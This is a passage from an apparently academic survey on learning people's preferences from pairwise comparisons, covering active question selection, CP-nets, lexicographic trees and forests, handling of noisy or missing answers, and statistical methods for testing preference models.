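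ALEC next compares water with tea. The earlier answers implied a ratio of 4, but the answer is 3, and the bound drops to 14%. Water also beats beer by 3 to 1, which lowers the bound to 5%, so ALEC can stop after eight of the 21 possible comparisons. Continuing until water had been compared with every other drink would have taken ten in total.

The simpler rule of stopping once the leader has beaten every rival directly needs few comparisons but is not always right. In simulations, a leader that had won all its comparisons also came first in the full set of comparisons in 83–96% of cases.

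In the main simulations, a typical answer was wrong by a factor of about 1.16, 1.35 or 1.65, depending on the error level. The table shows how often each method identified the best of 15 options after comparing 30 of the 105 possible pairs.

| Method | Factor 1.16 | Factor 1.35 | Factor 1.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 74.2% | 61.4% | 43.8% |
| ALEC without re-ranking | 79.9% | 66.5% | 49.9% |
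| Harker-log | 82.4% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
| ALEC | 82.1% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| All 105 comparisons | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

Harker-log adapts an older rule that selects the pair whose answer would change the estimated scores most. It did about as well as ALEC, with no statistically significant differences. With seven options, re-ranking after every answer made almost no difference. With 15 options, ALEC after 45 comparisons was about as accurate as comparing all 105 pairs at the two lower error levels, and 2.3 percentage points less accurate at the highest.

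Calvo Pascual and Mazurek then tested the stopping rule with 11 and 15 options. It saved 11–36% of the comparisons made after the initial ones, or 8–24% of all comparisons. The bound stopped 28–70% of runs, and the rest reached the limit of 2n. Of the runs stopped by the bound, at most 9.5% ended with an option more than 5% worse than the best, just within the 10% target. That figure comes from the noisiest setting with 15 options, and its 95% confidence interval is 6.6% to 13.5%. When they configured the system for smaller errors, the rate in the noisiest settings rose to 17–18%.

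The savings are relative to a limit that Calvo Pascual and Mazurek chose, so a lower limit would have made them smaller. A fairer test compares the rule with asking a fixed number of questions that is at least as high as the rule's average. With the recommended setting, the rule was significantly more accurate in only one of six scenarios and never significantly less accurate. Its main advantage is therefore that the shop can tell how far to trust a particular recommendation. With the same stopping rule, ALEC asked slightly more questions than Harker-log and found the best option 0.1 to 5.0 percentage points more often.

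These results come entirely from simulated users who could express their preferences as ratios, so the savings don't apply to buyers who say only which laptop they prefer.

### Ranking everything from inconsistent answers

If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, no option is best. Comparing two options and then comparing the winner with the third gives c if the first comparison is between a and b, but a if it is between b and c. Ailon instead looks for a full ranking that disagrees with as few of the person's preferences as possible. For these three options, every ranking disagrees with at least one preference.

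Ailon assumes that each pair has one fixed answer, so repeating a question is useless. If the best ranking disagrees with C of the n(n − 1)/2 answers, the goal is a ranking that disagrees with at most (1 + ε)C. The algorithm has four main steps:

1. Build a rough ranking with QuickSort. This picks an option at random, compares all the others with it, puts the preferred ones above it and the rest below, and repeats within each group.
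2. Check a random sample of pairs. If the ranking disagrees with many of them, stop working on this group.
3. Otherwise, look for options in the wrong place. For each option, sample comparisons with others at various distances in the ranking, and move it if that would remove enough disagreements.
4. Split the ranking at a random point in its middle third and repeat steps 2 to 4 on each part.

The result is an ordered list of groups. The system compares every pair in the very small groups. In the larger ones, a random sample of pairs is enough, because even the best ranking of such a group disagrees with many answers, so a few more disagreements add proportionally little. Random sampling fails when answers are nearly consistent, because C is then close to zero and even a few extra disagreements are large relative to it.

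Ailon proves that the number of questions grows at most in proportion to ε⁻⁶ n log⁵ n. For a fixed ε, this bound is far below the number of pairs only when n is very large. If ε is 0.1, ε⁻⁶ is a million. Even if the unstated constant in the bound were 1, the bound would exceed the number of pairs until there were tens of trillions of options. Ailon ran no experiments and calls for some to find out when the method beats random sampling.

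For a real list, the first step, QuickSort, may be the most useful. On its own, it takes an average of about 46 comparisons for 15 options and 11,000 for 1,000 options if the answers are consistent. If they are inconsistent, its ranking has on average at most three times as many disagreements as the best ranking.

Ailon's algorithm also can't restrict its search to rankings that fit a particular model, such as a linear utility, because it may split the options in a way that no such ranking allows. Ailon, Begleiter and Ezra (2011) developed a method without this limitation in *Active Learning Using Smooth Relative Regret Approximations with Applications*. It keeps one current ranking, uses sampled pairs to estimate how many more or fewer disagreements each alternative ranking would have, switches to the best alternative and repeats. According to Ailon, it also reduces the factor ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁴,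 or from a million to ten thousand when ε = 0.1.

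## Errors, ties and effort in people's answers

A count of questions measures a person's effort only if every question takes about the same effort, and it often doesn't. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed people who were classifying words as positive or negative. By the formulas they fitted, labelling one word takes 4.4 seconds. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it takes 6.5 seconds, and ranking all four and marking the last positive one takes 17.3. They also counted how many questions of each kind a learner needed to reach 75% accuracy with simulated annotators. Multiplying the two gives the total time:

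| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one word of four | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time. The task was classification, so the exact figures may not carry over to preferences.

Answering questions takes mental effort as well as time. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) reports a user study in which people rated the mental effort of three methods, with higher scores for more effort. Full rankings scored 2.25, pairwise comparisons 2.75, and a richer method that included setting exact values with sliders 3.75. The richer method led to significantly better results than the other two, so a designer might still prefer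 it for patient users.

### Many differences or close calls

Swaps should be among the easiest comparisons, because the person has only one difference to judge. Koriche and Zanuttini cite Green and Srinivasan for the view that people can compare outcomes meaningfully only if the outcomes differ on very few attributes. Health researchers also try to keep comparisons simple in discrete choice experiments, which are surveys that ask people to choose between described treatments or policies. According to *Attribute development and level selection for a discrete choice experiment*, too many attributes make answers more random and less consistent, and lead people to ignore some attributes. The survey in *Patient preferences for inflammatory bowel disease treatments* has 14 attributes but shows only four at a time. The two treatments being compared can also have the same value on some attributes,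 which reduces dropout and makes choices more consistent, according to research cited in the paper.

The halving questions for LP-trees do the opposite, since the first one for ten attributes sets five advantages against five others.

However, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the number of differences between options may matter less than how close the options are. Participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 questions, including six pairs of patients that appeared in every session. In the larger of the two studies, the patients differed in up to five features, such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list.

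People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time for the three pairs on which nearly everyone agreed, and 86–88% of the time for the three pairs that divided the participants. All five features differed in the three divisive pairs, but they also all differed in one of the pairs with 99% stability. Six repeated pairs are too few to rule out an effect of the number of differing features. In the divisive pairs, stability correlated with the gap between the two patients' scores under a Bradley–Terry model of the person's own answers (a correlation of 0.43).

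On one divisive pair, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it, so the changed answers didn't come from haste. A system could therefore treat a slow answer as a sign that the person found the two options nearly equal. Fatigue or boredom led many participants to stop early, and only 29 of the 82 answered all 600 questions.

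If questions are harder when the person finds the two options nearly equal, the halving questions may be hardest for the people whom an LP-tree describes worst. Someone who weighs all ten attributes may see little to choose between the options, while someone who decides by the most important attribute can ignore the other nine, however many differ.

### Slips, biases and missing preferences

A wrong or missing answer can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

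| Cause | If the system asks again | Effect on an algorithm that expects a clean yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The person usually corrects it | It may discard the true model |
| Systematic error | The person repeats it | It learns the wrong preference, often without a contradiction |
| Indifference | A forced answer may change | It records a preference that doesn't exist |
| Incomparability | A forced answer may change | It ranks options that the person can't rank |
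| Refusal | There may still be no answer | It can't tell which candidates to keep |

The question itself can cause systematic errors. *The Fold-in, Fold-out Design for DCE Choice Tasks* describes a survey about chronic lung disease with 15 attributes grouped into domains. Some questions gave all the attributes in a domain the same level, and others let the levels differ. Letting them differ made the choices more complex and gave that domain more weight. In a system that used only one format, the format's effect on the weights would have looked like part of the patients' preferences.

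Forcing people to choose when they have no preference can badly damage a structured model. In the simplest CP-net algorithm of Alanazi and colleagues, a person answers a question about each attribute in two opposite contexts, and the algorithm looks for a parent if the answers differ. Suppose Susan doesn't care which coat she wears and picks one at random each time. Her two answers differ half the time, and the binary search that follows always returns some parent. If she cared about only three of 1,000 attributes, about 500 of the others would get a false parent. Another version avoids this by having her answer every question in both directions, provided she can say no both times.

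Someone who says that neither of two options is better may be indifferent between them or may find them incomparable. The distinction matters because if a and b are equally good and b is better than c, then a is better than c. This doesn't follow if a and b are incomparable. One test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose a buyer can't choose between a laptop and a desktop, and the shop takes ten dollars off the laptop. If the two were equally good before, she should now take the laptop. If she still can't choose, they were probably incomparable, though the discount may just be too small for her to care about.

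In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 360 participants judge a computer's proposals for text summaries or photo colours through one of six interfaces, all with an "I don't know" option. They estimated with a statistical model that people who had to rank summaries without ties chose "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could declare ties. Forbidding ties therefore turned some would-be ties into missing answers.

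The program that chose the next proposals discarded ties and "I don't know" answers because it couldn't model them. Of the nine such programs that Ou and colleagues list, one models ties and none models "I don't know". But a tie can give more information than a choice. Suppose the buyer who trades speed for battery life declares a tie whenever her weight is within 0.05 of the tipping point. One tie then narrows the weight to an interval of width 0.1, which would otherwise take four questions that each halve the range.

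### One wrong answer in a binary search

Suppose the robot is again looking for a parent of Susan's shirt. On the first evening she had a trench coat, a large hat and black trousers, and preferred a red shirt. On the second she had a parka, a small hat and white trousers, and preferred a white shirt. Her jacket was black and her shoes were the same both times, so only the trousers changed her preference.

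1. The robot asks whether she would prefer the red shirt with the trench coat, the large hat and the white trousers. The right answer is no, but she is in a hurry and says yes.
2. The robot infers that the coat or the hat made the difference. It asks about the trench coat, the small hat and the white trousers, and she correctly says no.

The robot concludes that the shirt depends on the hat. Her second answer was right, but the robot had already ruled out the trousers, and correct answers to the remaining questions in that search could not have reversed this.

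With 1,000 attributes, the search takes up to ten questions. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Asking each question three times and following the majority raises this to 75%. Asking five times raises it to 92%, but takes up to 50 questions.

Those figures assume that the slips are independent. If Susan always overlooks the trousers when the robot describes a whole outfit, she will say yes all five times, and the robot will be more confident in the wrong parent. She may also remember what she said a minute ago and repeat it. Boerstler and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing the repeated pairs in with others, switching the patients' sides and reordering their features. Showing Susan pictures of the outfits might work better than repeating the question, because it changes the conditions that caused the mistake.

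### Wrong and missing answers in CP-nets

Alanazi and colleagues assume that the person always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeating it never helps. In their model, an adversary decides in advance which swaps the person will answer wrongly or with "I don't know". The learner can get around these answers only by asking about similar swaps.

Suppose Susan's wardrobe has ten attributes, each with at most two parents. To check her shirt preference with one outfit, the robot asks about the shirt with nine other outfits, each differing from the first in one item other than the shirt. Changing the jacket or the trousers reverses her preference, but changing any of the other seven does not. If she answers correctly, the majority is right by seven to two.

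The method works for n attributes with at most k parents each if n is greater than 2k + 2 and the faulty answers are sufficiently spread out. One version allows at most n − 2 − 2k missing answers among the n − 1 neighbours of each swap, and the other allows at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 wrong ones, where the brackets mean rounding down. For Susan's ten attributes, the limit is four missing answers or one wrong answer out of nine. The limit on wrong answers is slightly stricter than necessary, since two wrong answers would still leave a majority of five to four. The guarantee doesn't apply to her original six attributes.

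Missing answers take fewer questions to handle than wrong ones, because the robot can detect a missing answer and ask the neighbouring questions only then. Any answer might be wrong, so the version that handles wrong answers replaces every question with nine. This raises the maximum for ten attributes from 120 questions to 1,080, which would take three hours at ten seconds each. Alanazi and colleagues avoid repeating questions partly because repetition annoys people, but nine nearly identical questions might be just as annoying.

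No method can learn a rule if the faulty answers are concentrated on the swaps that show it. With six attributes, only eight swaps show which shirt Susan prefers with a white jacket and white trousers, one for each combination of coat, hat and shoes. If she answers none of them, the robot can't learn that rule. In general, with n attributes, 2^(n−1−k) missing answers are enough to prevent the robot from learning a rule with k conditions. For ten attributes and two conditions, that is 128 of the 5,120 swaps.

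Errors caused by a bias tend to be concentrated. If Susan overlooks the trousers in every description, her mistakes will cluster, and most of the neighbouring answers may be wrong too. The method therefore protects better against isolated misunderstandings than against a habit of ignoring an attribute.

### Letting people answer "neither"

*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries*, by Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, presents an algorithm in which a person compares two options that can differ in any number of attributes and chooses either one or neither. The algorithm is designed to learn a network that predicts well, even if its arrows are not exactly right.

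In one example, a shop sells guitars that differ in brand, body and colour. The algorithm first asks for a general preference on each attribute, such as gold over red, and uses the answers as default tables. It then asks the customer to compare random pairs of guitars. For each attribute, it looks for a table that fits all the answers, starting with tables that have no parents (other attributes the preference depends on), then trying one parent, and so on up to a limit. It accepts a table once the table fits a set number of relevant answers. This customer prefers red only for a light Fender, so the colour preference depends on both body and brand. Once the algorithm has accepted a table for an attribute, it can give both guitars the same value for that attribute, so the guitars in later questions differ in fewer ways.

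Guerin and colleagues tested this on simulated users with randomly generated CP-nets. For networks with as many arrows as attributes, the table shows how often the learned network agreed with the user's on pairs that the user could rank. In every row, the two networks gave opposite rankings in at most 4% of pairs. In the other pairs where they didn't agree, the learned network gave no ranking.

| Attributes | Agreed, 10 answers required | No ranking | Agreed, 20 answers required | No ranking |
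|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 2% | 98% | 0% |
| 8 | 77% | 20% | 75% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 33% | 53% | 46% |
| 12 | 65% | 34% | 42% | 58% |

With ten attributes and a requirement of ten answers, the algorithm asks for at most 100 comparisons plus the ten general questions. At ten seconds each, these would fit into a 20-minute session, though random pairs with many differences may take longer.

Requiring more answers made the larger networks worse. This may be because the stricter test left more attributes with their default tables, which have no parents, and a network with few arrows leaves many pairs unranked. Guerin and colleagues suspect overfitting, but that seems less likely because it should have produced more wrong rankings, and there were fewer.

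The "neither" answer lets the algorithm accept incomparable pairs, but it doesn't protect against mistakes. A table must fit every recorded answer, so one wrong answer can make the algorithm reject the right parents. The algorithm also never presents the same pair twice. Guerin and colleagues left the handling of inconsistent answers for future work.

### Comparisons from people who disagree

Pooling many people's answers creates contradictions even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 60 of a shop's 100 customers always choose yellow and 40 always choose black. If each contributes one comparison, the log looks the same as one from a single person who picks yellow 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives yellow a weight of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, a mild preference that none of the customers has. A second answer from each customer would reveal the difference, because these customers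 would all repeat their first choice, while people who each picked yellow 60% of the time would repeat theirs only 52% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logistic regression model to each of a person's sessions. Models of the same person agreed on 83% of all possible pairs, compared with 78% for models of different people. When a perfectly consistent rule gave the answers, the models agreed on only 89%, because each session had 60 questions.

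A pooled model also doesn't show how strongly people prefer one option to another. If yellow is worth 0.1 points more than black to each of the 60 customers and 0.9 points less to each of the 40, following the majority lowers average utility. Sometimes no single choice serves everyone well. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the October 2026 study that defines passive and active sampling schemes, gives an example with two responses and two equally common types of user, each valuing only a different one of the responses. Any rule that treats everyone alike achieves an average utility of 0.5, while a rule that takes each user's type into account can achieve 1.

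The study therefore learns a rule that depends on which groups a user belongs to, such as age groups. It tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, and on ratings of six answers to a science question by an AI model playing 16 personas. Each person or simulated rater contributed one comparison, generated from the ratings. The measure is distortion, the average utility a group would get from its best single rule divided by what it gets from the learned one. A distortion of 1 means that the learned rule is just as good, and higher is worse. The table shows the average for the worst-off group:

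| Method | Coffee | Science answers |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for everyone, uniform sampling | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Rule by group, uniform sampling | 1.091 | 1.099 |
| Rule by group, policy-adaptive sampling | 1.080 | 1.070 |

Policy-adaptive sampling, the study's active scheme, helped a little, but far less than taking account of groups. For the science answers, the adaptive method needed 674 comparisons, about half the total, to match the final result of uniform sampling. For coffee, it had no consistent advantage early on. The adaptive and uniform methods also scaled their updates differently, so the choice of pairs may not account for the whole gain.

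The study's theory suggests that adaptive sampling helps more when there are more options. With m options, the number of comparisons that guarantees a given accuracy grows with m − 1 for adaptive sampling and with m(m − 1)/2 for uniform sampling. These factors are 3 and 6 for four coffees, and 99 and 4,950 for 100 options. Both guarantees are upper bounds, and experiments with four and six options can't show whether the actual gap grows as quickly.

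### Correcting the model directly

A system can show a person what it has learned from their comparisons and ask what is wrong, rather than infer everything from comparisons alone. *Human-In-The-Loop Learning of Qualitative Preference Models* presents ILPref, a prototype web application that does this for LP-trees. The user chooses between pairs of cars, and ILPref fits a tree with a greedy method and draws its top few levels. The user can then change the order of the attributes or of their values. In the paper's example, the user says price should matter more than the number of seats, and a medium price is better than a low one. ILPref fits a new tree that obeys these corrections, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied.

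For an unconditional tree, saying that price matters more than seats gives the same information as one comparison that trades price against seats. The advantage of displaying the learned order is that the user finds the mistake. With ten attributes, any of 45 pairs could be in the wrong order, and a person may spot the wrong one at a glance. The display is therefore a practical form of equivalence query, at least for small models, because a person can check a list of ten attributes but not a conditional tree with 1,023 nodes.

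ILPref treats corrections as hard constraints, so no number of later choices can overrule one. This is risky if people's descriptions of their preferences are less accurate than their choices. Someone might insist that price comes first and then keep picking the more expensive car with more seats. Counting a correction as strong evidence, equal to several consistent answers, would let the system detect the conflict and ask about it. The developers had not yet tested ILPref with users when they described it, so there is no evidence on how many comparisons the corrections save.

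## Measuring accuracy and model size on held-out comparisons

A buyer may approve the tree that a program like ILPref shows her even if it would predict her next choices badly. The usual test is to hold back some of her comparisons at random, fit the model to the rest and count how many of the held-back ones it predicts correctly. High accuracy on the comparisons used for fitting doesn't guarantee high accuracy on others. For example, the tree that the greedy algorithm built from five of the computer buyer's choices agreed with all five but could get as few as 7 of the 28 pairs right.

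It also helps to report the model's size, such as its number of weights, rules or tree nodes, and to repeat the test after training on different numbers of comparisons, say 25, 50, 100 and 200. If accuracy is still rising at 200, more comparisons should help. If it has levelled off at 75%, the buyer's answers are probably noisy or her preferences don't have the assumed form.

CP-nets and some trees leave some pairs unranked, so evaluating them takes two measures. *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (2022) plots both the number of preferences a model predicts and the share of those predictions that are right. A model that ranks 60% of pairs and gets 98% of those right has an overall accuracy of only 79% if the other 40% are guessed at random. A model that ranks every pair with 88% accuracy would do better in that case.

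Designers often try several models and keep the best, and they need data separate from the test set to make that choice. *ConjointNet* (2025), for example, selects the version of its model with the best validation accuracy before testing it. Suppose a designer instead tries 20 models on the same 200 test comparisons, each model has a true accuracy of 85%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The best will score about 90% by luck.

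### How precise the result is

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they apply equally to preference models. If a model gets a share p of n independent test comparisons right, the 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model predicts 90% of 200 held-out comparisons correctly, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so its true accuracy is probably between 86% and 94%. Halving the margin takes 800 comparisons, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 3,500.

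The formula relies on a normal approximation that *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for fewer than a few hundred test items. With 18 correct out of 20, the formula gives a range of 77% to 103%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small samples, gives 70% to 97%.

The margin is also too small if the test comparisons come in groups. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error that accounted for the grouping was three times the simple one. Comparisons by the same person form a group too. In the extreme case where a model is either entirely right or entirely wrong about each person, 200 comparisons from ten people give only as much information about its accuracy as ten independent ones.

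Testing two models on the same comparisons makes it easier to tell which is better. Suppose one gets 90% of 200 comparisons right and the other gets 85%. If each model were tested on a different set of 200, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of 6.5 points, so it could easily be chance. But if both were tested on the same 200 and disagreed on only 14, with the first model right on 12 of those, the margin of error would shrink to 3.6 points.

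One buyer would need about 33 minutes to answer 200 test questions at ten seconds each, far longer than it takes to learn a small model. A shop can instead ask 200 buyers one random test question each. This measures the method's average accuracy across buyers, but not its accuracy for any one buyer.

### Test comparisons that mislead

Even randomly held-back comparisons can be too easy to predict. Suppose someone ranks ten cars consistently, which gives 45 comparisons, and the tester holds back a tenth of them. About 77% of the held-back comparisons follow from the remaining answers by transitivity. A program that applied transitivity and guessed the rest would score about 88% without using any of the cars' features.

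*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (2018) points out this flaw and adds a stricter test. Its program, ILASP3, learned prioritised rules from 60 people's comparisons of ten cars. In one run, the first rule for one user was to prefer hybrids. ILASP3 was right 88.0% of the time on randomly held-back pairs and 86.3% when the test held back every comparison involving one car. The second figure is more informative because transitivity can't help with a car that never appears in the training data. On rankings of ten types of sushi, ILASP3 scored 84% in the easier test, which is less than the guessing program would get.

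Comparisons chosen by an active method have the opposite problem, because they are often unusually hard. Suppose the buyer who trades speed for battery life has a true weight for speed of 0.6, and the model puts it at 0.55. The model is wrong only about pairs with tipping points between those two values. If tipping points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the model gets 5% of pairs wrong. If an active method has concentrated its questions between 0.5 and 0.7, the model gets 25% of those questions wrong. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Active Testing* that the points about which a model is least certain tend to be harder than average.

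If the model was also fitted to those questions, overfitting lowers the measured error. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes how the two biases can partly cancel, but a tester can't assume they are equal.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows how to use weights to correct the bias from active selection. Suppose a pool has 200 near-ties, of which the model gets 30% wrong, and 800 easy pairs, of which it gets 2% wrong. Its true error rate is 7.6%. On a test with 100 of each kind, the model makes about 32 errors in 200 comparisons, or 16%. A simplified version of the correction weights each comparison by 1/(Nq), where N is the pool size and q is the chance of selecting that comparison at each draw. Near-ties then have a weight of 0.4 and easy pairs a weight of 1.6, which brings the estimate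 back to 7.6%.

The correction works only if every pair has some chance of being selected, so it fails for a system that always asks the top-scoring question. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing at random some of the time. When the selection suits the test, weighted comparisons can give a more precise estimate than the same number of random ones. In this example, the 200 weighted comparisons are about as precise as 335 random ones.

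Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, further reduce the number of test labels needed by using another model's guesses. They subtract the part of the measured error that those guesses predict, after centring it so that the correction averages zero. If the correction is scaled optimally and has a correlation of 0.7 with the original estimate, it roughly halves the variance. They tested this on regression and image classification, not on preferences. For a shop with a large log, setting aside random comparisons is simpler.

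### Tests of lexicographic trees

In 2016, Liu and Truszczynski tested partial LP-trees, in which a path may leave out some attributes, on held-out comparisons. Options that reach the same leaf count as equally good. Liu and Truszczynski made twelve data sets from public classification data, each with 5 to 10 attributes that take at most four values. For example, one classification data set sorts 1,728 cars into four classes, from unacceptable to very good. Any car in a better class counts as preferred to any car in a worse one, which gives 682,721 comparisons. The smallest data set has 792 comparisons.

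For each data set, they drew up to 250 training comparisons at random, fitted an unconditional tree and tested it on all the remaining comparisons. They repeated this 20 times for each training size and averaged the results. They compared the greedy algorithm that tolerates mistakes with an exact search for the tree that agrees with the most training comparisons, which they call best agreement. They also ran the greedy algorithm on 70% of each data set, which is between 554 and 477,904 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of test comparisons predicted correctly:

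| Data set | Greedy, 250 comparisons | Best agreement, 250 comparisons | Greedy, 70% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 95.5 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Heart scans | 92.6 | 93.2 | 93.4 |
| Nursery applications | 91.7 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| Credit approval | 89.3 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
| Breast cancer | 88.2 | 88.4 | 90.7 |
| Mammograms | 86.8 | 87.5 | 88.2 |
| Cars | 83.6 | 84.8 | 85.8 |
| Radar signals (ionosphere) | 79.6 | 87.0 | 87.1 |
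| Vehicle outlines | 76.6 | 76.8 | 79.2 |
| German credit | 72.2 | 72.2 | 74.3 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 71.9 | 72.1 | 73.9 |
| Mushrooms | 70.3 | 84.8 | 71.6 |

With 250 comparisons, greedy trees exceeded 85% accuracy on six data sets and came within 2 percentage points of best agreement on all but two, the radar signals and the mushrooms. The poor mushroom result was due to the greedy algorithm, not a shortage of data. The greedy algorithm reached only 71.6% with 5,913 comparisons, while best agreement reached 84.8% with 250.

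For tic-tac-toe, the form of the model limits accuracy. Increasing the number of comparisons from 250 to 145,482 raised accuracy by only 2 points. A win depends on lines of three squares, which a model that ranks single squares in a fixed order of importance can't capture.

The greedy algorithm's running time grew in proportion to the number of comparisons. The exact search's running time grew exponentially with that number, and could exceed its 120-second limit with only 250 comparisons.

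In *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, Moussa and Liu (2019) find optimal lists by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by reusing the answers to smaller ones. This suits unconditional lists because which comparisons remain undecided depends on which attributes came earlier, not on their order. With ten attributes, the algorithm therefore considers 1,024 subsets instead of 3,628,800 orders. For near-optimal lists, Moussa and Liu use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. Its lists came very close to the optimal ones and predicted new preferences more accurately than the greedy algorithm's.

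### What derived data can show

These experiments are good evidence of how close a fast algorithm comes to an exact one, and of how much data a tree needs to capture regularities that nobody designed for it. They are much weaker evidence about shoppers, because no person made any of the comparisons.

Eight of the twelve data sets have only two classes. For example, a model of the mushroom "preferences" only has to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. For the vehicle outlines and the wines, Liu and Truszczynski chose the order of the classes arbitrarily. The comparisons are also transitive, so they contain none of the changes of mind that real people show. The accuracy figures leave out pairs from the same class, which make up 54% of all pairs of cars. A real buyer would have preferences between many of those cars, and those preferences might be the hardest to predict.

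Studies of real consumers disagree about how well lexicographic models predict preferences. *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* tested them on the preferences of 339 people for smartphones and 201 for computers. In the smartphone data, lexicographic rules predicted held-out answers better than some standard additive models. *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences* used a similar fitting method in an online study and found that the lexicographic model was less accurate overall than standard conjoint analysis, which adds up a score for each feature. The lexicographic model did better when people had ranked the options than when they had rated them. A designer should therefore test both forms on the buyers in question rather than assume either.

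### Overfitting and the size of a tree

A model overfits when it fits chance patterns in its training data that don't hold for new comparisons. Conditional trees are especially prone to this because each branch divides the data further, leaving fewer comparisons to support each preference. If a buyer answers wrongly 10% of the time, a preference based on one comparison has a 10% chance of being wrong, while one based on the majority of nine independent comparisons has less than a 0.1% chance.

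The number of training comparisons also limits the size of a greedily learned tree, since the algorithm adds nodes only while there are comparisons left to decide. With 250 comparisons, the tree has at most 250 nodes. A conditional tree on ten four-valued attributes could have 349,525 nodes, but the trees that Liu and Truszczynski learned from 120,657 German credit comparisons averaged only 190 nodes.

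They measured size as the number of local preferences in a tree. Averaging their results over the twelve data sets, with 70% of the comparisons used for training, gives this trade-off:

| Form of tree (greedy algorithm) | Accuracy | Local preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 85.3% | 8 |
| Unconditional importance, preferences with at most one parent | 86.2% | 22 |
| Conditional importance, unconditional preferences, built level by level | 86.3% | 31 |
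| Conditional importance, unconditional preferences, built branch by branch | 86.2% | 73 |
| Both conditional | 87.2% | 70 |

The fully conditional trees were 2 points more accurate than the unconditional ones but about nine times as large. Most people could check a list of eight preferences, but few would check seventy. Building the trees in the third row level by level instead of branch by branch more than halved their size with no loss of accuracy.

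### Forests of small trees

A system can learn many trees and combine their votes instead of choosing one tree. *Democratic Approximation of Lexicographic Preference Models*, by Yaman, Walsh and colleagues, did this with lexicographic models that all fit the observations. Liu and Truszczynski learned forests of 5,000 trees, training each tree on 50 comparisons drawn at random from the training data. A majority vote of the trees decides which of two options is preferred.

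Voting helps because different trees make different mistakes. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Real forests gain less, because their trees learn from the same data and share many mistakes.

A forest can also represent preferences that no single LP-tree can, such as the ranking produced by weights of 0.45 for a laptop, 0.35 for yellow and 0.20 for a writer. Three unconditional trees can reproduce this ranking by majority vote if they order the attributes by importance as type–colour–drive, colour–type–drive and drive–type–colour. The first tree wrongly ranks a black laptop with a read-only drive above a yellow desktop with a writer, but the other two rank this pair correctly, and the majority vote is correct for all 28 pairs.

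The next table compares trees and forests when 70% of the data is available for training. The first column of figures gives the average over all twelve data sets.

| Model | Average | Cars | Radar signals | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unconditional tree, greedy | 85.3% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 71.6% |
| Unconditional forest, greedy | 87.0% | 91.9% | 83.0% | 78.8% |
| Unconditional forest, best agreement | 89.5% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 90.2% |
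| One conditional tree, greedy | 87.2% | 86.0% | 90.4% | 76.6% |
| Conditional forest, greedy | 89.3% | 91.4% | 89.5% | 91.8% |

The greedy unconditional forest beat the single tree on every data set except the radar signals, where the greedy algorithm had already done badly with little data. Best agreement is practical for forests because each tree has only 50 comparisons to fit, and it improved on the greedy forest on all twelve data sets except the cars and the vehicle outlines. Liu and Truszczynski attribute such cases to overfitting, which is plausible, since the tree that best fits 50 comparisons may not be the best for the other half a million. Forests of 2,000 trees were almost as accurate as forests of 5,000.

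The forests that produce these gains are much harder to read. A forest of 5,000 unconditional trees can contain up to 50,000 local preferences, compared with about eight in a single tree. ILPref therefore groups similar trees and displays one from each group, measuring the distance between two trees by the number of pairs of options they order differently. The displayed trees give the buyer an idea of the forest, but correcting one doesn't directly correct the forest's vote.

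### Finding the best option in a forest

In a single tree, the best option is easy to find by taking the preferred value at each node. A majority vote may have no best option at all. Suppose three small trees rank laptops by speed, battery life and screen respectively:

| Laptop | Speed | Battery life | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | High | Medium | Low |
| Y | Medium | Low | High |
| Z | Low | High | Medium |

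X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so the shop has nothing to recommend.

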